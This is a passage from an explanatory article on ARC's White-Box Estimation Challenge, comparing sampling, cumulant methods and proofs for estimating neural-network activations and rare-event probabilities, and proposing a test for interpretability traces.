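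In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of width 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, though the final results were still pending at the time of the announcement. For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers chose 16 layers of width 1,024 to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers of width $n$. The ratio $L/n$ fell from $1/8$ in the first phase to $1/64$ in the second, the same as for the networks with four hidden layers on which their method beat sampling.

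One contestant, skye_nygaard (2026), reports in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* that running the networks on a fixed set of carefully spaced inputs scored 4.2 times better than the reference result for random sampling. Another contestant, Pepper (2026), reports on a method that combines cumulants with learned corrections in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, whose text Claude Opus 5 wrote. The method's error was about four times that of sampling at evenly spread points with the same number of operations. Tracking the full set of third-order cumulants would have required 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire budget. When Pepper supplied the true means and second moments at every layer, the method's error was 4.7 times lower than that of sampling, so the main difficulty seems to be keeping the description of the activations accurate through 32 layers.

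### What each method guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | What can go wrong | Trained networks covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ runs | It misses events much rarer than $1/N$ | Any network one can run, including large language models |
| Compact proof | A bound that is certain to hold over the whole stated set of inputs | The bound can be too loose to be useful | Small models on mathematical tasks |
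| Heuristic estimate | A small average error over random weights, in the cases with a theorem | The network may have structure that the estimate ignores | Partial results for two-layer MLPs with a trained second layer |

Sampling is hard to improve on for measuring the output correlation. In the toy model with independent inputs, a sample of 10,000 texts would usually estimate the correlation of 0.58 to within about 0.01. But sampling would work the same way on a model nobody understands, so an accurate measurement is not evidence that a trace is correct.

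An estimate depends on assumptions that can fail without warning. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is $10^{-18}$ if the conditions are independent, which is far too small to measure by sampling, but $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher, if they always occur together. A proof would have to establish independence or allow for the worse case.

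Nobody in this line of work has derived an output correlation of a trained language model from its weights. Researchers can already run a more modest test: measure the joint distribution of the early features on a sample of texts, apply the relations stated in the trace, and compare the predicted correlation with the measured one. They should repeat the test on texts where the features occur together more or less often, because a trace that correctly gives the relation as "$a$ and $b$" should predict how the correlation changes, while one that wrongly gives it as "$a$" would keep predicting 1.
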